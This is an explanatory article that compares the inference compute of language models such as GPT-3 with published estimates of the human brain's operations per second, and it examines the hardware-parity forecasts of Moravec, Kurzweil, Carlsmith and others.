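# Language model inference compute compared with estimates of the human brain's operations per second

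## What is being compared, and the hardware-parity idea

Since the 1980s, forecasters of artificial intelligence have tried to estimate how many elementary calculations, or operations, a computer would have to perform each second to do the work of a human brain. The figures they commonly use run from about 10^13 (ten trillion) to 10^16 (ten thousand trillion). Anyone who knows the size of a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can count the operations it performs. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, performs about 10^12 operations per second when it writes at the speed of ordinary speech, which is a tenth of the lowest brain figure and a ten-thousandth of the highest.

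GPT-3 failed at many tasks that people find easy, but Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, reported that human evaluators had difficulty telling its news articles from those by human writers. Either writing such prose takes only a small part of what a brain can do, or a machine can do the brain's work with far less arithmetic than estimates of the brain's operations per second suggest, or both are partly true.

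### Hardware parity as three claims

Hardware parity is the approach that forecasts human-level AI from the date when affordable computers match the brain's estimated operations per second. In *Power and Presence* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec argued that the growth of computing power sets the pace at which intelligent machines arrive. He rated the brain at 100 million MIPS (millions of instructions per second), or 10^14 instructions per second. He also attributed the slow progress of AI research from 1960 to 1990 to hardware, because individual AI programs had only about 1 MIPS to run on, which he reckoned was barely the power of an insect. In his account, results improved once researchers had faster machines. The inventor Ray Kurzweil also made hardware-parity forecasts.

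The approach contains three separate claims, and any of them could fail while the others hold.

One claim, sufficiency, is that a computer that reaches the brain figure has enough processing power to do what a brain does, if it has the right software. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, found anything from 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second plausible. He thought 10^15 was more likely than not to be enough, given the right software, which may be very hard to create. The lack of a human-level program on a large enough supercomputer therefore does not refute the claim.

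Another claim is that the brain figure is necessary, so a computer far below it cannot do the job. Moravec assumed something like this when he rated animals and machines by the smallest general-purpose computer that could mimic their behaviour. Carlsmith, who did not assume it, compares his method to counting the bricks in an old bridge in order to plan a new one. The count may show that 100,000 bricks are enough, but it reveals little about the minimum. The claim can be read strictly, to mean that no possible program could manage with less, or practically, to mean that such programs may exist but engineers and training methods cannot find them. Compute counts for language models bear most directly on this claim, because they can fall below the brain range.

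The remaining claim is that human-level AI will arrive roughly when hardware that matches the brain estimate becomes cheap. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) expected such hardware to become cheap in the 2020s. The claim also assumes that programmers will have suitable software ready once they can afford the machines. Carlsmith notes that Moravec and Kurzweil both recognized this problem and offered further arguments to address it. Moravec argued that a lack of computer power was holding AI back at the time.

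Moravec accepted that a machine could match people at a single skill with much less computing power than a brain. He observed that chess computers reached the world champion's level when their specialised chips had about one thirtieth of the power he estimated for the human brain. He took this as support for his estimate, since Garry Kasparov might plausibly apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one in thirty. A defender of hardware parity can make the same argument about language. A language model's low operation count is therefore evidence against the need for brain-level hardware only to the extent that the model does a broad share of human intellectual work.

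### Operations, instructions and tokens

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one addition or multiplication of two numbers that the computer stores in a form like scientific notation. The plural, FLOPs, is a count of operations, and FLOP/s is a rate, the number of FLOPs per second. They differ like kilometres and kilometres per hour, and confusing them can easily make a comparison with the brain wrong.

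MIPS, the unit of the older forecasts, is also a rate, but an instruction may fetch a number from memory or compare two values rather than do arithmetic. Treating Moravec's 10^14 instructions per second as 10^14 FLOP/s is therefore a loose conversion, though probably a tolerable one when the estimates themselves span a factor of a thousand. Carlsmith uses a brain figure in FLOP/s to describe a computer that could match the brain's performance, so the figure doesn't imply that neurons do floating-point arithmetic.

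A language model handles text in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. In English, a token is about three quarters of a word, according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*. The model consists of parameters, which are numbers set during training and fixed while the model runs. To produce a token, the computer runs a forward pass, in which it turns the text so far into lists of numbers, sends these through many layers in sequence, and scores every possible next token. The computer then picks one, appends it to the text and starts again.

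Nearly all the arithmetic in a forward pass is matrix multiplication, and a tiny example is enough to show what it costs. Suppose a layer takes in three numbers and puts out two. Each output depends on each input, so the layer has six parameters. For each parameter the computer multiplies an input by that parameter and adds the product to a running total. Six parameters cost six multiplications and six additions, or twelve FLOPs. The proportion stays the same at any size:

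FLOPs per token ≈ 2 × active parameters

Active parameters are the ones a model uses to process a given token. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues set out the rule of about two FLOPs per active parameter per token in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). Brown and colleagues applied it to GPT-3, and *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) still uses it. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, all of them active, so each token takes about 350 billion FLOPs. The rule covers the tokens a model reads as well as the ones it writes.

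It is an approximation that mainly omits part of attention, the step in which the model relates the current token to earlier ones. The compute for that part grows with the length of the text. Kaplan and colleagues put it at 2 × layers × context length × width, where width is the length of the list of numbers that each token carries from layer to layer. A model with their standard proportions has about 12 × layers × width² parameters, so the extra compute equals the main term only when the number of tokens in the text is twelve times the width. For GPT-3, with a width of 12,288, that is about 147,000 tokens, and GPT-3 accepted at most 2,048. The omission matters more for models that process whole books.

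GPT-3 is a dense model, which *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) defines as one that uses every parameter for every token, except those in the table that converts tokens into numbers. Many newer models use a mixture of experts instead. Their layers contain many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small routing component sends each token through only a few of them. *ÜberWeb* (2026) lists one such model, Trinity Large, with 400 billion total parameters and 13 billion active per token. Trinity Large needs about 26 billion FLOPs per token, while a dense model of the same total size would need 800 billion. The computer must still keep all 400 billion parameters in memory, since the next token may go through different experts.

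### Two human speeds

Estimates for the brain are in operations per second, so comparing them with a language model's operations per token requires deciding how many tokens per second count as human speed.

Speech gives the firmest estimate of how many tokens a person produces per second. The review *Augmentative and Alternative Communication (AAC) Advances* puts natural speech at 125 to 185 words a minute, and *Optimizing Speech-Input Length for Speaker-Independent Depression Classification* (2025) measured an average of 143. At about 150 words a minute, a person says 2.5 words per second. Dividing by 0.75 words per token gives a speech pace of 3.3 tokens per second. That conversion is reasonably close to the ratio in the corpus that Kaplan and colleagues used, which had 16.2 billion words and 22.9 billion tokens, or 0.71 words per token.

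But people think more than they say, so *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025), from the research group Epoch AI, starts from human thought at about 380 words a minute. That is 8.4 tokens per second, or roughly 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour working day. This estimate is less certain than one for speech, because much thought may not be in words. The essay *Counting AGIs* gathers several other benchmarks, including one for inner monologue by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner and a deliberately generous one by Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy.

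| Human activity | Words per minute | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Typing | 52 | 1.2 |
| Inner monologue (Aschenbrenner) | 75 | 1.7 |
| Speaking: speech pace | 150 | 3.3 |
| Reading | 238 | 5.3 |
| Thinking (Epoch AI): thinking pace | 380 | 8.4 |
| Writing, thinking and speaking combined (Davidson) | 600 | 13.3 |

Aschenbrenner's and Epoch AI's estimates of the speed of human thought differ by a factor of five, but this difference is too small to explain the gap between GPT-3's compute and the brain's. Even at Davidson's 13.3 tokens per second, GPT-3 performs only about 4.7 × 10^12 FLOP/s, less than half the lowest estimate for the brain.

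### Four ways of counting

People who talk about the computing power a model "uses" may mean any of four quantities.

FLOPs per token depends almost entirely on the model. It is the same on a laptop as in a data centre, at any generation speed. This makes it useful for comparing models, but brain estimates are in operations per second, so comparing a model with the brain also requires the model's speed in tokens per second.

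A model's FLOP/s at a stated speed is its FLOP per token multiplied by tokens per second. GPT-3 needs about 1.2 × 10^12 FLOP/s at speech pace and 3 × 10^12 at thinking pace. Because this is a rate, it can be compared directly with the range of estimates for the brain. The comparison assumes that a token from a model is worth as much as a token from a person, which is doubtful for hard problems.

FLOPs per finished task does not need that assumption. It counts the arithmetic for every token the model reads and writes to finish the task, including the reasoning tokens it produces before answering. OpenAI does not show these as part of the answer but bills for them as output, so a two-line reply can use thousands of tokens. Epoch AI reports that GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, typically uses between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a software task that takes a person an hour. An hour at thinking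 pace is only about 30,000 tokens. The matching quantity for the brain is its rate multiplied by the time the person needs. At 10^13 to 10^16 operations per second, one hour comes to 3.6 × 10^16 to 3.6 × 10^19 operations.

Rated capacity is the FLOP/s that a manufacturer states for the machine on which the model runs. Buyers pay for this capacity, and hardware-parity forecasts extrapolate it. It tends to be far larger than the FLOP/s used by any one conversation. A chip has to fetch the active parameters from memory before it can compute a token, and it often reaches the limit of its memory bandwidth, the number of bytes it can move per second, long before its arithmetic units are busy. Companies reduce this problem by answering many users at once, so that one fetch serves many conversations, but Epoch AI still assumes that chips running models achieve only 5 to 30 per cent of their rated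 speed.

Token order imposes a further limit, because the computer must finish each token before starting the next. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* calculates that Nvidia's H100 chip, rated at around 10^15 FLOP/s, could in theory run a model that needs 10^11 to 10^12 FLOPs per token at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens per second. A single stream of text on hardware of that generation reached only about 50 tokens per second. One conversation would then use between 0.5 and 5 per cent of the chip's rated capacity, or less than 0.5 per cent at speech pace.

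Epoch AI's own calculation shows how much the choice of comparison can change the result. It estimates that OpenAI had enough chips in 2025 to perform about 10^25 FLOPs a day for its users. Dividing that by the daily operations of a brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s gives the equivalent of roughly 100,000 people. Dividing the tokens the same chips produce by the token equivalent of a day of human thinking gives 80 million, and dividing them by the tokens GPT-5 needs for a day's worth of software tasks gives 2.4 to 24 million. Epoch AI stresses that these figures apply only to work the models can do.

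Training compute is a separate quantity. The developer trains the model once, before anyone uses it. Training takes about 6 FLOPs per active parameter for each token, with 2 for the forward pass and 4 for the backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the parameters. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) gives GPT-3's total as 3.14 × 10^23 FLOPs over 300 billion tokens. With the same compute, the finished model could write about 900 billion tokens, which would take about 8,500 years at speech pace. The brain range is an estimate of the compute needed to run a mind that has already learned, so it should be compared with the compute needed to run a model. Training still matters to the timing claim, because a computer that can run a human-level program may be far too small to create one.

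## Where the brain estimates of 10^13 to 10^16 operations per second come from

Unlike a chip, a brain has no manufacturer's specification for operations per second, so researchers have to estimate the figure. They choose something in the brain to count, decide how many computer operations each item is worth, and multiply. Both choices can vary widely. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*, a survey from a research group that studies the future of AI, found published estimates between 10^12 and 10^28 operations per second.

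Much of that spread arises because researchers were estimating different things. Some estimated how fast a computer must be to do what a brain does, and the range of 10^13 to 10^16 operations per second comes mainly from them. Others estimated how fast it must be to simulate brain tissue in detail, and they produced most of the very high numbers. The computer scientist Merkle (1989) tried three calculations that gave different answers and settled on the same range of 10^13 to 10^16 in *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain*.

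Carlsmith (2020) describes four ways to estimate the brain's computation in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, which summarizes a study for which he consulted more than 30 experts. The functional method takes a part of the brain whose work a machine can already do and scales up the machine's computation to the whole brain. The mechanistic method adds up the computation needed to model the brain's signalling. The limit method derives an upper bound from the brain's energy use, and the communication method bases its estimate on how fast the brain moves information around. Carlsmith gives the mechanistic method the most weight but warns that all the results are rough, partly because neuroscientists often do not know what task a given group of cells performs.

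### Scaling up from the retina

Moravec used the functional method. He started with the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot vision programs were already doing something like its job. According to Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, a human retina has about 100 million neurons and sends its results to the rest of the brain through a million fibres in the optic nerve. Each fibre reports on one patch of the image, signalling either an edge or a movement. He reckoned that the retina processes about ten such images per second, and that a robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. The calculation is then short:

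1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 10^9 instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS

The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so scaling up an estimate of 10^9 instructions per second for the retina gives 10^14 instructions per second, or 100 million MIPS, for the whole brain.

The weak point in Moravec's estimate is the factor of 100,000 he used to scale from the retina to the whole brain. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he says that in the early 1970s he compared switching operations in the brain with those in computer circuits and got about 10^12 operations per second. For his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he estimated 10^9 for the retina, scaled it up by the number of neurons, and got 10^13 for the brain. Ten years later he kept the retina estimate but scaled by volume, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in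 the retina, and got 10^14. The neuron counts he gave in 1998, 100 million for the retina and 100 billion for the brain, differ by a factor of only 1,000, which would have given 10^12. Carlsmith tried scaling by mass, volume, neurons, synapses and energy use, and found factors from 10^3 to 10^6, which would put the brain anywhere from 10^12 to 10^15 using Moravec's retina estimate.

Moravec also checked his estimate using memory. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, stores about one byte, the brain holds 100 million megabytes. Computers had long come with roughly one megabyte of memory per MIPS, so a machine with that much memory would run at about 100 million MIPS. This agrees with his earlier estimate but is weak evidence for it, because by his own account the ratio reflects what computer buyers found convenient.

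He assumed very efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together, not programs that simulate each neuron. Dividing 10^14 instructions per second among 100 billion neurons leaves 1,000 per second for each, which is too few to simulate a neuron that can fire 1,000 precisely timed pulses in a second.

Merkle made a similar calculation with different inputs. He assumed that each output cell of the retina compares the centre of its patch of the image with the surroundings, which takes about 100 additions, and does so about 100 times per second. A million cells then perform 10^10 additions per second. He took the brain to have between 100 and 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, which gives 10^12 to 10^14 operations per second for the whole brain.

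Both men may have underestimated how much the retina computes. Carlsmith points out that it also anticipates motion, signals when something expected fails to appear, and adapts to different lighting. He considered neural networks trained to predict when the retina's output cells fire. Scaled up to a whole retina, these networks need roughly 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, at least ten thousand times Moravec's figure. That would imply 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s for the brain. Carlsmith gives this estimate little weight because nobody has shown that the retina's job requires networks of that size.

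### Counting spikes at synapses

The commonest way to estimate the brain's computing power is to count signals between neurons. A neuron signals by firing a brief electrical pulse, a spike, along a fibre that branches out to other neurons. At each synapse the spike can release chemicals that make the receiving neuron slightly more or less likely to fire. The estimate has three inputs:

operations per second = synapses × spikes reaching each synapse per second × operations per spike

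Merkle multiplied 10^15 synapses by ten spikes per second, counting one operation per spike, and got 10^16 operations per second. Kurzweil reached about the same figure in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. According to Carlsmith, Kurzweil assumed 10^11 neurons with 1,000 connections each, and a reset time of five milliseconds, so that each connection could act 200 times per second. That comes to 2 × 10^16, which Kurzweil rounded to 10^16.

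Kurzweil's other calculations gave lower results. He got 10^14 calculations per second from work on simulating how the auditory system locates sounds. He got 10^15 from a simulation of part of the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain. The simulation required about 10^4 calculations per second for each neuron, which he multiplied by 10^11 neurons. In 2012 he estimated that the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, consists of about 300 million units he called pattern recognizers, each needing about 300,000 calculations per second, for a total of about 10^14. The usually quoted 10^16 is the top of his range for reproducing what the brain does. His estimate for simulating a particular person's personality was much higher, at 10^19, because he allowed 1,000 calculations for every spike at a synapse to cover complicated interactions in the receiving neuron's branches.

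The main problem with the 10^16 estimate is that it assumes too high a firing rate. Neurons can fire more than 100 times per second, but spikes use too much energy for all of them to do so. Carlsmith relies on a 2003 calculation by the neuroscientist Peter Lennie, who used the cortex's energy supply to calculate that its neurons fire on average about 0.16 times per second. Even with assumptions that understate the energy a spike uses, Lennie got only 0.94. An average of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Electrode recordings show higher rates, possibly because researchers tend to record from active cells. At Carlsmith's rate of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, Kurzweil's 10^14 connections carry only 10^13 to 10^14 spikes per second, which is 100 to 1,000 times fewer than 10^16.

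Carlsmith's own count of synapses is higher. He estimates about 10^11 neurons with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each, which gives 10^14 to 10^15 synapses. Together, these synapses receive between 10^13 and 10^15 spikes per second.

He then has to put a price on a spike. His low price is one FLOP. A spike either arrives or does not, and when it arrives it raises or lowers the voltage of the receiving neuron by an amount that depends on the strength of the synapse. A computer can represent this by adding one number to another. The numbers need not be precise: most of the estimates he collected put the strength of a synapse at somewhere between one and five bits of information, so he guesses that 8-bit arithmetic would do, where a standard FLOP uses 32 bits. His high price is 100 FLOPs. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar had argued that the effect of a spike rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds,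 and that following this curve takes 40 FLOPs. Carlsmith covered that and added a margin for complications he might have missed. The extremes are:

10^14 synapses × 0.1 spikes per second × 1 FLOP = 10^13 FLOP/s

10^15 synapses × 1 spike per second × 100 FLOPs = 10^17 FLOP/s

A working model must also determine when each neuron fires. The brain has far fewer neurons than synapses, but a program may have to update each neuron hundreds or thousands of times per second, whether or not it fires. The very simple rule used in many artificial neural networks takes about 100 FLOP/s per neuron when recalculated every 10 milliseconds. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, a classic set of equations for the currents through a neuron's membrane, takes about a million. For 10^11 neurons, the total is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, the same range as for synapses. The two ranges do not confirm each other, because Carlsmith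 says his choices of low and high values were neither principled nor fully independent.

The compute needed for learning is harder to estimate because there is no agreed theory of how brains learn. Carlsmith allows at most another 100 FLOPs per spike for it. Some changes, such as the growth of new connections, are so slow that modeling them should take little compute, and several of the experts he consulted thought that learning would roughly double the compute needed to model a brain that could not learn. He includes learning because the brain can learn new tasks. A running language model learns only in a limited way, from the text before it, so his total includes compute for an ability that the model largely lacks.

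He assumes that the brain's other signals, such as hormone-like chemicals that spread through the tissue and direct electrical contacts between cells, add little to the total. Most are slower, less precise or rarer than ordinary spikes, and he had the impression that most experts with a view consider them secondary.

### Could the synapse calculation be far off?

Carlsmith's estimate could be too low if the timing of events matters more than he supposes. He counts operations at a synapse only when a spike arrives. Many brain simulations instead update every synapse at every time step, and with 1,000 steps per second and one FLOP per synapse per step, that requires 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s. Single neurons may also be more complicated than the simple models allow. Carlsmith cites work by David Beniaguev and colleagues, who in 2020 trained an artificial network to imitate a detailed computer model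 of one type of cortical neuron. The network had seven layers with 128 channels each and required roughly 10^10 FLOP/s. If every neuron in the brain needed as much, the total would be 10^21 FLOP/s. It is unclear what this result implies for the brain, because the network was copying a simulation, including any details that don't affect what the neuron contributes.

The calculation may also be too high. Some neurons in the cortex have thousands of synapses, but many neurons elsewhere have far fewer, so 10^14 is a better guess for the whole brain than 10^15. The evidence on energy suggests a firing rate near the bottom of Carlsmith's range. Together these give 10^13 to 10^14 spikes per second. One FLOP per spike may even be too many, since some of the processing in a neuron's branches might be simple logic, such as checking whether several neighbouring synapses were active together. On this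 view, 10^14 FLOP/s is a cautious upper limit for human-level AI, given good enough software.

Learning is the main reason to doubt a figure this low. The changes inside a synapse that store a memory may depend on several interacting chemical quantities that change many times per second, even when no spike arrives. If tracking them took 1,000 FLOPs per synapse per second, which current measurements can't rule out, 10^14 synapses would need 10^17 FLOP/s.

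Carlsmith found the arguments for a lower figure more persuasive on the whole. Neurons are noisy and often duplicate one another's work, so a model that tracks each of them may do much unnecessary arithmetic. The brain also evolved with slow, unreliable cells and limited energy, and its design could never be restarted from scratch. Carlsmith thought 10^15 FLOP/s was more likely than not enough to match the brain, and put the chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed at under 10 per cent.

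### Checks from energy and communication

Another estimate uses the brain's energy supply and needs no count of synapses. Merkle calculated how far nerve impulses can travel on the power available to the brain. A fatty sheath covers many nerve fibres except at small gaps about a millimetre apart, and the impulse jumps from gap to gap. After each jump the cell has to recharge its membrane, which takes about 5 × 10^-15 joules. The brain runs on about 25 watts, of which he allowed 10 for useful signalling. Dividing 10 watts by the energy per jump gives 2 × 10^15 jumps per second.

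To convert jumps into synaptic operations, Merkle needed the typical distance between synapses. A person can recognise an image in about 100 milliseconds. In that time, a signal crosses perhaps 100 millimetres of brain and can pass at most 100 synapses, because each delays it by about a millisecond. He therefore assumed one synapse per millimetre, which gave the brain a limit of 2 × 10^15 synaptic operations per second. Divided among his 10^15 synapses, that is two spikes per second for each. Like Lennie's figures, his energy limit implies a lower rate than the ten spikes per second he assumed in his other calculation.

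Landauer's principle, which gives the least energy any device must use to erase one bit of information, suggests a much higher ceiling. Carlsmith calculates that an ideal computer running on the brain's 20 watts could perform about 7 × 10^21 standard FLOPs per second, or about 10^19 if its multiplication circuits worked like current ones. He thinks the brain's requirement probably lies below this ceiling, but the principle does not prove it. The brain does not have to erase bits the way a FLOP does, and in theory a computer can do long calculations while erasing very few.

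Estimates based on the brain's communication disagree. AI Impacts used traversed edges per second, a measure of how quickly a computer can follow links through a large network. Treating each spike at a synapse as one link followed, the group estimated that the brain manages between 1.8 × 10^13 and 6.4 × 10^14 per second. The ratio of FLOP/s to this measure was fairly steady across eight supercomputers, and applying it to the brain gives roughly 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. But the AI researcher Paul Christiano, whom Carlsmith consulted, compared the brain's communication with that of a single Nvidia V100 chip and judged the brain to be no better, which suggests 10^14 FLOP/s or less. Supercomputers have a lot of arithmetic capacity relative to their communication capacity, and there is no particular reason to expect a brain to have the same balance.

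### Working backwards from AI systems

By the late 2010s, computers could do more of the brain's tasks than edge detection. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, applied the functional method to higher-level tasks in a 2019 report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He took AI systems that came close to human quality at a narrow task, found the FLOP/s each needed to work at human speed, and estimated what share of the brain's activity the task would use. Dividing the system's FLOP/s by that share gives an estimate for the whole brain.

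| Task | Machine's FLOP/s at human speed | Assumed share of brain activity | Implied FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying ten images per second | 10^10 | 1/1,000 | 10^13 |
| Transcribing speech as it is spoken | 10^9 | 1/1,000 | 10^12 |
| Translating one sentence per second | 10^11 | 1/100 | 10^13 |

Drexler chose the shares by judgement rather than measurement. For images, he assumed that the equivalent of 1 per cent of the visual cortex, which makes up more than a tenth of the brain, could do what the image classifier does. He gave the translation system a share of human language processing that covers vocabulary, grammar and idiom but leaves out broader understanding. Readers can substitute their own numbers, and he argued that his conclusion holds even if they differ considerably from his. For the image comparison to put the brain above 10^15 FLOP/s, classifying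 images would have to occupy less than one part in 100,000 of the brain. He concluded that a machine of 10^15 FLOP/s, which cost about $150,000 in 2017, probably equals or exceeds the brain's raw capacity. He also thought Moravec's figure of 10^14 was too high, because an active retina probably does more computation than the same volume of ordinary brain tissue. Correcting for this would lower the figure to below 10^13.

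Carlsmith tried the same approach on vision and got a much less definite result. The image classifier he used also needed about 10^10 FLOP/s at ten images per second. But people recognise far more categories than the 1,000 it had learned, and changes to a picture too small for a person to notice can fool such networks. He therefore multiplied the classifier's compute by 10 to 1,000 to estimate what human-quality vision would need. He also allowed for the task using a smaller share of the brain, down to a few parts in 100,000. This gave a range of 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s for the whole brain. Drexler's low figures depend on the assumption that the machines did the same job as the part of the brain he compared them with. Establishing that two systems do the same job is also the main difficulty in comparing language models with people.

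### Simulating a brain in detail

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then both at the same Oxford institute, had a different purpose in their 2008 report *Whole Brain Emulation*. An emulation is a simulation of a particular brain, detailed enough to behave as that brain would. The authors did not know how much detail this requires, so they priced several levels. AI Impacts lists the three that participants at their workshop found most plausible:

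- 10^18 FLOP/s for a spiking neural network, which tracks when each neuron fires and how its synapses pass the signal on;
- 10^22 for electrophysiology, which adds the electrical behaviour of the parts of each neuron;
- 10^25 for the metabolome, which adds the concentrations of chemicals in the cells.

Their full list runs from 10^15, for a model that leaves out individual spikes, to 10^43, for one that includes the random behaviour of single molecules. These estimates were rough, and Carlsmith notes that the inputs for the spiking network seem to multiply to ten times the stated total. The neuroscientist Henry Markram has given figures of 10^18 FLOP/s for a very detailed simulation and about 4 × 10^29 for one that follows molecules.

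Experiments have not settled which level of detail would be enough. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, but as of Carlsmith's 2020 report, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like a real one across a wide range of situations. Better recordings alone might not help. In 2017, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated microprocessor, the 6502, in which they could observe and alter everything. They found interesting patterns in the data but could not use them to work out how the chip processes information.

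Simulating a device can take far more computation than doing its job. A laptop can multiply two numbers in a few steps, but it would need vastly more to get the same answer by simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator. The Super Nintendo ran at about 3 megahertz, but reproducing its behaviour exactly, down to the timing of its chips, took a PC running a thousand times faster, at about 3 gigahertz. Less faithful programs that could still play the games ran on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s. If brains are similar, a program that does what neurons achieve could need much less computation than even Carlsmith's simple model of them. We can only guess how much less, because no one yet has the equivalent of the game's rules for the brain.

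### What each figure counts

Writers often put these estimates on one scale as if they were all in the same unit, but the operations are of different kinds.

| Estimate | Operations per second | One operation is | The aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 and 1998 | 10^13, then 10^14 | a computer instruction | match performance |
| Merkle, 1989 | 10^13 to 10^16 | an addition, a spike at a synapse, or a millimetre of nerve impulse | measure the brain's own activity |
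| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10^16 | a calculation, one per synaptic event | match performance |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | 10^18 to 10^25 | a FLOP | copy the mechanism |
| Drexler, 2019 | below 10^15 | a FLOP | match performance |
| Carlsmith, 2020 | 10^13 to 10^17 | a FLOP | match performance by modelling the mechanism |

The choice of unit can change an estimate as much as the biology does. Merkle's 10^16 is the number of spikes at synapses per second, which equals 10^16 FLOP/s only if each spike counts as one FLOP. At Carlsmith's high estimate of 100 FLOPs per spike, it would be 10^18 FLOP/s. Moravec's instructions and Drexler's FLOPs are more similar units, since both men counted the operations a computer performs to carry out a task.

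Carlsmith's estimate combines the aims of copying the brain and matching its performance. He models cells and synapses, but only in as much detail as he thinks the brain's abilities require, and the machine need not resemble a brain in any other way. Moravec and Drexler do not require any resemblance. A language model's operation count should be compared with these estimates of performance, because its designers did not set out to copy brain tissue. The emulation figures estimate how much compute it might take to run a copy of someone's brain, so a language model that uses far fewer than 10^18 operations per second is not evidence against them.

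These estimates do not give the minimum computation needed to do what the brain does, because a computer might use a more efficient method. Christiano suggested to Carlsmith that there could be exceptions, since he expected that for at least some tasks the brain's method is close to the most efficient possible and uses most of the brain's resources. If he is right, a computer that performs far fewer operations per second than the brain would fail at those tasks, however good its software. Carlsmith did not investigate the idea, and neither man identifies the tasks in his argument.

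## GPT-3: counting the operations of a published model

GPT-3 is a convenient first case because OpenAI published its dimensions. Brown and colleagues describe a model with 96 layers, a width of 12,288 and a maximum input of 2,048 tokens. These three numbers are enough to calculate the parameter count and the FLOPs per token, and to check how much computation the usual rule leaves out.

### From layers to operations per second

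Each layer has two parts. The attention part contains four square grids of parameters, each 12,288 by 12,288. The feed-forward part then processes each token separately. It stretches the token's list of numbers to four times the width and shrinks it back, which takes as many parameters as eight more grids. With twelve grids to a layer:

12 × 12,288² × 96 layers ≈ 173.9 billion parameters

The table that converts tokens into numbers has a row for each of 50,257 possible tokens and adds about 0.6 billion. The total agrees with the 174.6 billion that Brown and colleagues used in their own compute calculations and rounded to 175 billion elsewhere. At two FLOPs per parameter, that comes to 3.5 × 10^11 FLOPs per token, before adding the part of attention that grows with the length of the text. The formula that Kaplan and colleagues give for it, applied to a full text of 2,048 tokens, comes to:

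2 × 96 layers × 2,048 tokens × 12,288 = 4.8 × 10^9 FLOPs per token

That is 1.4 per cent of the main term. The last token of a full text needs twice as much, or less than 3 per cent, because the model compares it with every earlier token and then blends in information from them. A token halfway through has only half as many earlier tokens, so the formula is about right on average. The true figure is lower, because half of GPT-3's layers compare each token mainly with nearby ones.

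Brown and colleagues ignored this term in their calculations, as researchers typically do, according to *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025). The omission matters less for larger models. For the smallest GPT-3 model, with 125 million parameters and a width of 768, the same calculation gives 15 per cent.

At three speeds, GPT-3 compares with the two ends of the brain range as follows:

| Speed | Tokens per second | GPT-3's FLOP/s | Share of 10^13 | Share of 10^16 |
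|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech pace | 3.3 | 1.2 × 10^12 | 12% | 0.012% |
| Thinking pace | 8.4 | 2.9 × 10^12 | 29% | 0.029% |
| Fast machine output | 50 | 1.75 × 10^13 | 175% | 0.175% |

Fifty tokens per second is more than 2,000 words a minute, far faster than anyone talks. GPT-3 would have to generate about 29 tokens per second to match the lowest estimate of the brain's operations per second, and about 29,000 to match the highest.

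The table covers only the tokens GPT-3 generates. In many of Brown and colleagues' tests, the prompt was much longer than the answer because it included worked examples of the task, typically 10 to 100. Processing a full prompt of 2,048 tokens takes about 7 × 10^14 FLOPs. A brain running at 10^13 operations per second would need 72 seconds to perform that many, and one running at 10^16 would need less than a tenth of a second. If the lowest brain estimate is right, GPT-3 could use more computation than a person to give a one-word answer.

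### What GPT-3 could do in 2020

Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3's prose by showing short news articles to about 80 people in the United States. Each person judged whether a human or a model had written each of 25 articles, roughly half of which were by humans. They were right 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. With a deliberately bad model, they were right 86 per cent of the time. Accuracy for GPT-3 was also 52 per cent in a second experiment with articles of about 500 words.

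Fooling readers in this way takes little computation. When readers judged whether a person or a model with 13 billion parameters had written a text, they were right 55 per cent of the time. Generating text at the pace of speech, that model performs less than 10^11 FLOP/s, which is under 1 per cent of the lowest estimate for the brain.

Accuracy in arithmetic depended much more on model size. The 13-billion-parameter model got only about half of two-digit additions right, while GPT-3 got all of them right after seeing examples. GPT-3 solved 80 per cent of three-digit additions, about a quarter of four-digit ones and about a tenth of five-digit ones. Brown and colleagues searched its training text for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found only 17, so it had probably not memorized the answers. Many of its errors were also the kind people make when calculating, such as forgetting to carry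 a one.

GPT-3's other results were uneven. It scored 65 per cent on analogy questions from the SAT, the American college entrance exam, compared with 57 per cent for the average applicant. It did no better than chance at deciding whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. It chose the right ending for a short passage 79 per cent of the time, against about 96 per cent for people, and it could almost never reverse the letters of a word. Its longer texts sometimes repeated or contradicted themselves. Brown and colleagues noticed that it struggled with questions about everyday physics, such as whether cheese will melt in a fridge.

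Later models have overcome most of these weaknesses, but in 2020 hardware parity could still be defended. GPT-3 used less computation than a brain and was also less capable than a person, roughly as one would expect under that approach.

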